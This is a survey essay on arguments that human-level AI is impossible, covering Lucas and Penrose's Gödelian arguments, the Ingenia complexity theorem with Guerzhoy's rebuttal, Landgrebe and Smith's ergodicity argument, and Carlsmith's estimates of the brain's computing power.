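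Lucas also allows that a machine might become so complex that nobody could predict its behaviour even in principle, and that it might then answer the Gödel question correctly. He would no longer call it a machine and would say that its builders had created a mind. He therefore leaves open whether people could build something with human-level intelligence, but denies that it could work on purely mechanical principles.

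### Do people know that they are consistent?

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas answers that our contradictions are mistakes and that we withdraw one side when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything at all. But people could hold contradictory beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says that they might reason by a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, or that the contradiction might lie so deep in their beliefs that they never use it.

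Lucas adds that a machine that corrects its errors would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, but this is not true of every such machine. The theorem applies to systems whose theorems a machine can list. If a machine can withdraw a statement at any later time, there may be no mechanical way to list the statements it will never withdraw.

Even if people are consistent, they may be unable to know it. If a mathematician's reasoning is a consistent formal system, then by the second incompleteness theorem she cannot prove its consistency with that reasoning alone. Lucas replies that the theorem rules out only a formal proof inside the system, and that a mind can argue informally from outside it. But if the mind is a machine, its informal arguments are part of what the machine does, so Lucas is assuming that the mind is not a machine. He also holds that we must assume our own consistency to think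 at all. He may be right, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we might still be inconsistent.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that the formal system behind human reasoning might be too complicated for us ever to understand well enough to use Gödel's method on it. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas later answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They could help him write out the Gödel sentence, which is a mechanical task once someone has the program. But they would also have to establish that the program is consistent, and there is no guarantee that anyone could.

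C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have blind spots of the same kind. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a fundamentally different type of mind from his.

### Penrose's new argument

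Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book argues in part that mathematicians do not discover truths using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this and sees no threat to AI in it. If some sound system $F$ captures our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to tell that $F$ is sound.

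Penrose considers this implausible, because we would surely recognise the basic rules of our own reasoning as valid. Chalmers replies that $F$ might be a simulation of a whole brain, which would not look like a neat list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent list, but a single "rule" on it might be as complicated as the original program. In a reply to Chalmers and others, Penrose (1996) adds that natural selection is unlikely to have produced an algorithm that handles advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. But selection for a general ability would explain our capacity for advanced mathematics equally well if that ability were computational.

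*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more original argument, which does not require anyone to inspect $F$ and find it sound. A mathematician who is shown $F$ reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am $F$, meaning that $F$ captures every method of proof available to me.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so $F$ is sound. Let $F'$ be $F$ with the statement "I am $F$" added. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so $F'$ is sound too.
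3. By Gödel's theorem, $G(F')$ is true and $F'$ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that $G(F')$ is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am $F$. Those are exactly the resources of $F'$, so $F'$ can prove it after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not $F$.

She could say the same about any other system she was shown. Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious flaws of earlier versions, and that the problem is her certainty that her own methods are sound. He shows that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction.

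Write $B(A)$ for "I believe $A$", where belief means the complete certainty that mathematicians have in a proof. Suppose that a reasoner can do Peano arithmetic, knows that it draws simple logical inferences, and knows that whenever it can assert something, it can also assert that it believes it. Suppose finally that it is certain it never believes a falsehood, so that it asserts $\neg B(\text{false})$. Gödel's technique of self-reference provides a sentence $G$ for which the reasoner can prove

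$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G).$$

If the reasoner believed $G$, it would believe that it does not believe $G$. It would also believe that it does, and so would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out for itself, which gives

$$B(G) \rightarrow B(\text{false}).$$

Since it asserts $\neg B(\text{false})$, it must assert $\neg B(G)$, which is equivalent to $G$. But once it asserts $G$, it must also assert $B(G)$, which contradicts $\neg B(G)$.

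This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so a mind with non-computational powers would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own soundness. Chalmers concludes that Penrose should have rejected the assumption that we are certain of our own soundness, rather than the assumption that our reasoning is computational.

Penrose answers that self-trust is harmless if it covers only statements that a particular computation never halts. A Gödel sentence can take this form, since it amounts to saying that a search for a certain proof never ends, but Chalmers's sentence about belief cannot. Penrose imagines an oracle that asserts a statement of this form exactly when it is true. The oracle can privately trust all its own assertions without contradiction.

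The oracle example is correct, but it does not seem to be enough to support the new argument. The mathematician relies on conclusions of the form "if I am $F$, then...", and "I am $F$" is not a statement that some computation never halts. She therefore has to trust her reasoning about a wider range of statements than the oracle asserts, and the example does not show that she can safely do so. Penrose says he does not regard the new argument as the real reason to reject a computational account of the mind. He found the simple version persuasive as a graduate student in the early 1950s and still does.

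Feferman does not discuss the new argument, an omission Penrose regretted, but he corrects several technical errors about Gödel's theorems elsewhere in the book. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both agree that they do not settle the dispute. Feferman's criticism is especially useful because he shares Penrose's conclusion. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since mathematicians reach proofs through insight and rules of thumb rather than by searching mechanically through every possible proof. Yet he says that Penrose's argument does not strengthen that conviction. His own reason counts against one crude type of program, the kind that searches through every possible proof, and today's AI systems that produce proofs do not work that way.

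### Real mathematicians and ideal ones

Mathematicians sometimes accept false proofs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used one example against Penrose. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can recognise in principle.

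The argument is therefore about an ideal mathematician. Penrose grants that it may seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational even if their ideal is not, but he asks how they could then come so close to it. But computers can approximate an ideal that they cannot reach. No program can decide for every computation whether it will halt, but programs can decide very many cases, and better programs can decide more. So even if ideal mathematics were beyond computation, a machine might still do as well as the best human mathematicians.

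Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems. Diophantine problems concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, and no proof that a human mind could conceive would settle an absolutely unsolvable one. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude it. If it is true, human mathematics has limits, which machines might share. Feferman reports that the logician George Boolos thought it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine, so even Gödel's more cautious conclusion may be less informative than it seems.

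Penrose concedes that, when the question is stated in terms of unsolvable problems, an algorithm equal to human mathematical understanding does not seem out of the question, though he still thinks it very improbable. This position is much weaker than a proof that no such algorithm exists.

### Quantum processes in neurons

If human thought is not computable, something in the brain must do what no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide this, because a quantum computer may be faster than a Turing machine but can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore looks to a future theory in which gravity makes quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their structure.

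In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long the necessary quantum states could survive in warm brain tissue before interactions with their surroundings destroyed them. He arrived at $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-20}$ seconds, which is at least ten billion times shorter than the $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds that the relevant processes in neurons take. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of state. They estimated $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds and argued that shielding inside the cell could extend this to the time scale of neurons. So the proposal depends on whether neurons provide such shielding.

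Other objections don't depend on these calculations. Stanley Klein, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Penrose accepts that neurons fire by classical processes. Klein also finds no account of how quantum processes could change the connections between neurons in ways that classical processes could not. Even long-lived quantum states in microtubules would not be enough to support Penrose's theory, since their collapse would also have to be non-computable. The main reason to believe the collapse is non-computable is the argument from Gödel's theorem, and Chalmers thinks that readers who reject the argument have little reason to accept the physics.

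### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same mathematics to prove a more limited result. They consider systems that may either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate, on whatever grounds.
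- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, a system $A$ that uses no randomness and always responds in finite time must judge whether a given program always finishes. The proof uses a program that asks $A$ whether that same program always finishes. If $A$ answers that the program always finishes, the program goes into an endless loop. If $A$ gives any other response, including "don't know", the program stops at once.

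If $A$ answered that the program always finishes, the answer would be false. An accurate $A$ therefore never gives that answer, so the program always finishes. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be accurate can follow this proof and reach that conclusion, but $A$ cannot give that answer without making it false. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may run forever.

The result has a version with a time limit. For any number of steps $T$, one can write a program that uses $A$ to predict whether the program will still be running after $T$ steps. The program stops if $A$ answers yes and otherwise loops forever. If $A$ answered yes too early, the program would stop before step $T$ and $A$ would be wrong. An accurate $A$ that runs for less than roughly $T$ steps must therefore abstain. But a person who trusts $A$ to be accurate can prove that the program won't stop in time, and the proof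 is short and stays the same length however large $T$ is.

Retraining does not remove the limit. A new system $A'$ might solve the problem that $A$ could not, but one can then write a program that consults $A'$ instead.

None of this shows that people can do something that machines cannot, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to show it. The onlooker in the proof need not be human, since a second program that assumed $A$ was accurate could give the same proof and solve the problem. The difference is between a system and outsiders who trust it, much as everyone except Lucas can assert Whiteley's sentence.

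The definition of human-level reasoning is also unusually strict, since one unsolved problem disqualifies a system. Whether a system meets the definition also depends partly on what people assume. The onlooker's proof assumes that $A$ is accurate, so someone who doubts $A$ has no proof that the program finishes. A system could therefore fall short of human-level reasoning because people began to trust it, even if its abilities stayed the same.

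The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that makes occasional mistakes, as human mathematicians do. Panigrahy and Sharan partly address this with a version for systems that give probabilities. If such a system always responds and its stated probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. In each case they build the problem around the system's own response, and they accept that the system could still solve a vast number of other interesting problems.

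## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be learned or modelled

Even if a computer could in principle do everything a brain does, someone would still have to find the right program. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that learning the program from data would take an astronomical amount of time, however good the data and the learning method. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence, so there would be no program for a computer to run. Both groups accept that the mind is part of the physical world.

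### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation but reject the common inference that engineers will therefore soon build machines that have it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behaviour under ideal conditions, and they ask how hard the task is.

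Each example pairs a situation $s$ with a behaviour $b$ that a person might show in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The length $n$ of the situation strings measures how complex situations can get. A probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ fixes how often each pair turns up, and Ingenia can draw pairs from it repeatedly. In situation $s$, people might show any behaviour in a set $B_s$, which is part of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

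$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The left side is the chance that $A$ responds to a random situation as a person might. Blind guessing would succeed with probability $|B_s|/|B|$, and $A$ only has to beat that by $\epsilon(n)$. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours were suitable in each situation, guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time, and $A$ might pass by being right 2 per cent of the time. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ must be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed number $d$ they stay above $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large. They may shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast.

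Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They make it easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors, a suitable algorithm exists, and Ingenia may use any method to find it, including methods nobody has invented yet. The algorithm may also be quick to run, so any difficulty lies in finding it. They argue that if this version is intractable, real engineers, who work with messy data from the internet, must face a task at least as hard.

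### NP-hardness and the Ingenia theorem

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$. For an input of size 100, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where anyone can quickly check a completed grid, but completing one seems to require trying many possibilities. Most computer scientists believe that problems like this are hard to solve, but nobody has proved it.

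A reduction uses a method for one problem to solve another. Anyone who can sort a list of numbers can quickly find its median, so finding the median reduces to sorting. If finding the median were intractable, sorting would be too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve enormous sudokus, plan the world's shipping routes and break modern encryption.

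Van Rooij and colleagues reduce a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning. The input is a source of examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string and $y$ is 0 or 1, together with a size limit $k$. The task is to decide whether an efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or whether no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

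Telling these cases apart can be hard, despite how different they are, because a short program can scramble its input so thoroughly that its output looks like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program. Checking a proposed program takes only some fresh examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with $k$. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara settled a long-standing question by proving that learning programs is NP-hard, using reductions that may involve random numbers. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from this work.

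Their proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, set $K = k$, and let $M$ learn from the examples.
3. Test the algorithm that $M$ produces on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the algorithm with the best score.
5. If its score is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

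If a perfect program exists, each run of $M$ has a non-negligible chance of finding a program that beats coin tossing, so repeated runs will almost certainly find one. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, the chance of five hundred failures in a row is less than 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, $M$ cannot find one that does. Running $M$ repeatedly therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem is intractable, so $M$ cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. Like most results of this kind, it depends on the unproven belief that no fast method exists for all of NP.

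They conclude from the theorem that engineers might manage very simple situations, but that any attempt to reach situations of human complexity would consume an astronomical amount of time and data. They say systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human only in careless tests and go wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building separate models of language, perception and reasoning would not help, because if engineers could combine them efficiently, they would have an efficient solution to the whole problem. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, co-author Olivia Guest says we would run out of natural resources long before getting close to human-level AI.

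### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof $M$ has to learn from whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples. The contradiction arises only if $M$ works for every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, and the appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper does require $M$ to work regardless of the distribution.

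With that requirement, the proof is valid but shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof does not show whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that a machine can learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts specific to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can tractably learn to classify these photographs, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. That task is obviously easy to learn, so the objection holds even if ImageNet is intractable in theory and engineers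 were lucky to succeed.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition on a list. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works when each condition mentions only two variables. An argument that a particular list is hard therefore has to use facts about that list. Human behaviour similarly has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people speak in sentences.

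The gap also undermines the claim that the real problem is at least as hard as the idealised one. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring success on data unlike anything people produce. The paper does not show that these changes make the task easier overall.

### Attempts to repair the proof

One could argue that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little, since a computer can efficiently produce endless gibberish that no person would write. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

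A more promising repair starts from people's ability to carry out algorithms. If someone can follow any set of instructions with pen and paper, then human behaviour includes the outputs of every program, including some that no learner can predict. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly reverse it. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. When they carry out complicated ones, they write down intermediate steps, and data that included those steps might make the learning problem much easier. Without the steps, the problem can be too hard for people as well as machines. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, so a machine that failed to do so would not fall below the human level.

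Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is better than another when averaged over all conceivable problems, but the right bias can make an enormous difference on a particular type of problem. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design well suited to photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a suitable bias for human-level intelligence, but nobody has proved that we can't.

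Children are a useful test of the claim because they learn to behave like other people from a fairly small sample of behaviour. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain runs a learning algorithm that does this with limited resources. Presumably evolution gave it helpful biases. A defender of the theorem could say that engineers will never discover those biases, but the theorem doesn't support that claim, which is about engineers and evolution.

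Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy or a repaired proof. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they repeat that AI systems are decoys and cite the 2024 paper in support.

Even a successful repair would leave two gaps in the argument. First, NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it doesn't determine when a problem becomes unmanageable, so the human level might lie before or after that point. Second, Ingenia's goal is to reproduce what people do, whereas a human-level machine only has to do the same work at least as well. A program could prove theorems in a way no mathematician would, and so fail to imitate human behaviour, yet still be better at mathematics.

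Guerzhoy stresses that he has not proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable. They are right that anyone who calls it inevitable needs to show that there is a feasible way to find it. But engineers often try things without a guarantee of success, and most forecasts of human-level AI claim only that it is likely.

### From a gamble to "no adequate model"

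Landgrebe and Smith presented their argument in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and restated it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). There they reason that computers run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can build an adequate model of a system, then no amount of computing, however fast, will reproduce what the system does.

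Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems such as living organisms. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and respond differently in different contexts, and even their range of possible states changes. They think human intelligence is the product of such a system. Conversation is one of their main examples, because the speakers keep changing both the context and their own intentions.

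The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its possible states don't divide into separate regions, each with some probability of containing the process, that it can never leave. In that case, the average of a quantity $X$ over one long run equals its average over many separate runs:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

Rolling a fair die is ergodic in this sense, since one die rolled a thousand times and a thousand dice rolled once both average about 3.5. Suppose instead that you pick at random between a die that always shows 1 and a die that always shows 6, and then keep rolling the one you picked. If many people do this, the average across them is still about 3.5, but each person's average is either 1 or 6. This process is non-ergodic because each person's average depends on which die they picked.

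Landgrebe and Smith borrow a subtler example from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round of a gamble, a fair coin determines whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But over a long run you will win about half of the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Your typical factor per round is therefore $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. If a large crowd starts with £100 each, then after a hundred rounds the average is about £13,000, while a person with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 50 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

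Training adjusts a machine learning model to reduce its average error on a set of examples. This average reliably predicts the model's error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing cases from outside that distribution, so low error in training does not guarantee good performance later. They conclude that nobody can sample human intelligence well enough to train an adequate model of it.

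The gamble shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. The process is non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A machine could also learn it from examples by recording the factor by which wealth changes in each round. Wealth never settles into a fixed distribution, but this factor has the same distribution in every round. Whether one can learn from the past may depend on finding the quantity that stays stable.

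Landgrebe and Smith accept that their example is much simpler than a real complex system, and they say one cannot generally treat non-ergodic phenomena as regular. Their conclusion therefore depends on the empirical claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns. This is a matter of degree, since they accept that language models capture most of the rules of syntax. They also move too quickly from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A driver who moves to a new country has no guarantee that old habits will work there, but most do.

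### The answer to Deutsch's principle

Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems assume a fixed function and a fixed region, and don't show that training will find the right network. This reply is fair, because the dispute is about whether the right network can be found.

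Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system seems a more serious threat to Landgrebe and Smith's view. They note that the principle is a conjecture. They also say that a simulation would need the equations governing the brain, which nobody has, and its exact starting state, which nobody could measure. That state involves roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic process and would not predict an open environment.

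The measurement argument is strong against proposals to copy a particular brain atom by atom. But on this argument the dynamics would still be computable if we knew them, and Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. They are therefore arguing about what is possible in practice, although they call human-level AI mathematically impossible. The starting state also matters less if the goal is a human-level mind and not a copy of a particular one, because a slight error in it might change the train of thought without making the mind less intelligent. An emulation might also need far less detail than the state of every particle.

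The point about the single path does not show that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence. Every person also follows a single path through life and cannot predict an open environment. A simulated brain that dealt with surprises as well as the original would have human-level intelligence, even if it predicted none of them.

### What kind of "cannot"?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith switch between two meanings of "cannot". Sometimes it means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and sometimes that no such method could exist. Their conclusion needs the second meaning, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first.

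Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Rapaport finds nothing like it in the book. Landgrebe and Smith often describe the limits of "existing" or "known" mathematics, and they grant that mathematicians will discover new types of models. To rule out a sufficiently large advance, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is only an appeal to authority, and that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus. He adds that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith says these systems can be understood and are algorithmic.

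The book also argues that even approximate models must fail because their errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts do go wrong in this way after a week or two. But a forecaster can keep correcting the forecast with new measurements every hour, and an intelligent agent can likewise correct its predictions by observing what happens. Exponential error limits how far ahead such an agent can plan, but people can't reliably plan very far ahead either, and the agent can still act sensibly over the next few minutes.

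### Does a machine have to model a brain?

The whole argument depends on Landgrebe and Smith's premise, stated early in the book, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport rejects this, arguing that AI researchers want a machine that does what intelligent people do, and that it may do so by a different method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked in 1977 that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

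Even when a machine needs a model, the model doesn't have to be complete. A glass of water is a complex system, but engineers model how the water moves accurately enough for their purposes. A balloonist would gain nothing from tracking every atom in the balloon. Rapaport argues that models are usable because they leave things out, since an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

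He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith hold machines to a higher standard than people. For driverless cars, they ask for the sort of reliability a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough for most purposes. Landgrebe and Smith similarly cite a machine that misses a pun or gives a routine answer to a cry for help, but people sometimes do both. This reply shows that machines' failure to be perfect isn't evidence that they won't reach the human level, though it doesn't show that they will.

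Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His main point is that ruling out one method does not rule out every method. He suspects that statistical learning alone is not enough, and he suggests combining it with programs that reason explicitly, or raising a machine from "childhood" among people, as Turing proposed in 1950. Rapaport wrote this in July 2023, and his low opinion of the language models of that time may not apply to later ones, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

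### People face new situations too

If the world is non-ergodic, people have the same problem as machines, because their habits come from past experience and the future may differ from it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what we call intelligence.

People do seem to be prepared for new situations. An adult who handles an unfamiliar emergency has decades of experience, an education and a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that preparation helps, then the past contains patterns that remain useful in new situations, and a machine might learn some of them too. If it doesn't help, human success is hard to explain. Rapaport asks whether humans are supposed to have some vital power that machines lack, but Landgrebe and Smith cannot claim that they do,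 because they are strict materialists.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the brain is itself a complex system and responds to the world directly, without running a mathematical model, much as a river flows downhill without solving equations. The new edition of their book adds that much of human skill operates below consciousness and leaves no data for a machine to learn from, which resembles Denning's point about tacit knowledge. Brains may work this way, but to show that computers can't match the results, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that brains achieve and that no program could achieve by other means. Their general claim that complex systems resist modelling doesn't identify it.

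Landgrebe and Smith predict that if testers keep giving machines new material that developers can't train on, the machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long questions put to language models are sequences nobody has written before, and the models answer many of them correctly. A more plausible version is that machines will become unreliable when circumstances keep changing in ways their training didn't cover. Landgrebe and Smith are confident of this, but they acknowledge that models have kept making measurable, though more modest, gains on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

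## Measuring and simulating brains

An argument that a computer could do everything a brain does can leave open how powerful the computer would have to be. Some researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match a brain's work, which bears on whether today's computers are powerful enough. Others copy the nervous systems of small animals into software and see how the copies behave, which bears on whether anyone would know what to run on those computers.

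### From synapses to operations per second

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. If its voltage rises past a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. At junctions with other neurons, called synapses, the spike triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and the weights change as the brain learns.

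Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce these events:

1. The brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
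3. Reproducing what one spike does at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 operations. A single addition can apply the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. The higher figure leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

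The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, which used an average of 100 spikes per second, and some neurons can fire even faster than that. For the lower rate, Carlsmith relies partly on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones, so recordings can overstate the average. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

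The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple model that updates every millisecond takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about $10^{15}$ for the whole brain. The electrically realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about $10^{17}$ for the whole brain. Both totals fit within Carlsmith's range. He considers it plausible that learning fits within it too, and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, would add little, but he says neuroscientists disagree about these claims.

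Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he puts the chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 per cent. Both estimates assume the right software is available.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, whose job engineers could already imitate. According to Carlsmith, he estimated in 1988 that this job takes about $10^9$ calculations per second and scaled the figure up to $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. This method avoids having to decide which biological details matter, but it assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. Signals in the retina, however, flow almost entirely in one direction, and its cells lack some of the processing found in the cortex.

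It also isn't clear how much computing the retina does. Later researchers predicted the behaviour of its output cells with artificial neural networks, and the networks that Carlsmith lists need at least $10^7$ FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million or so output cells needed its own network, a retina would take $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these results little weight, since a method that needs less computing might do the same job.

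Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked what it would take to copy a brain's mechanisms, and gave a separate answer for each level of detail. These are some of their figures, as Carlsmith and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* report them:

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | The combined activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ |
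| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the strength of each synapse | $10^{18}$ |
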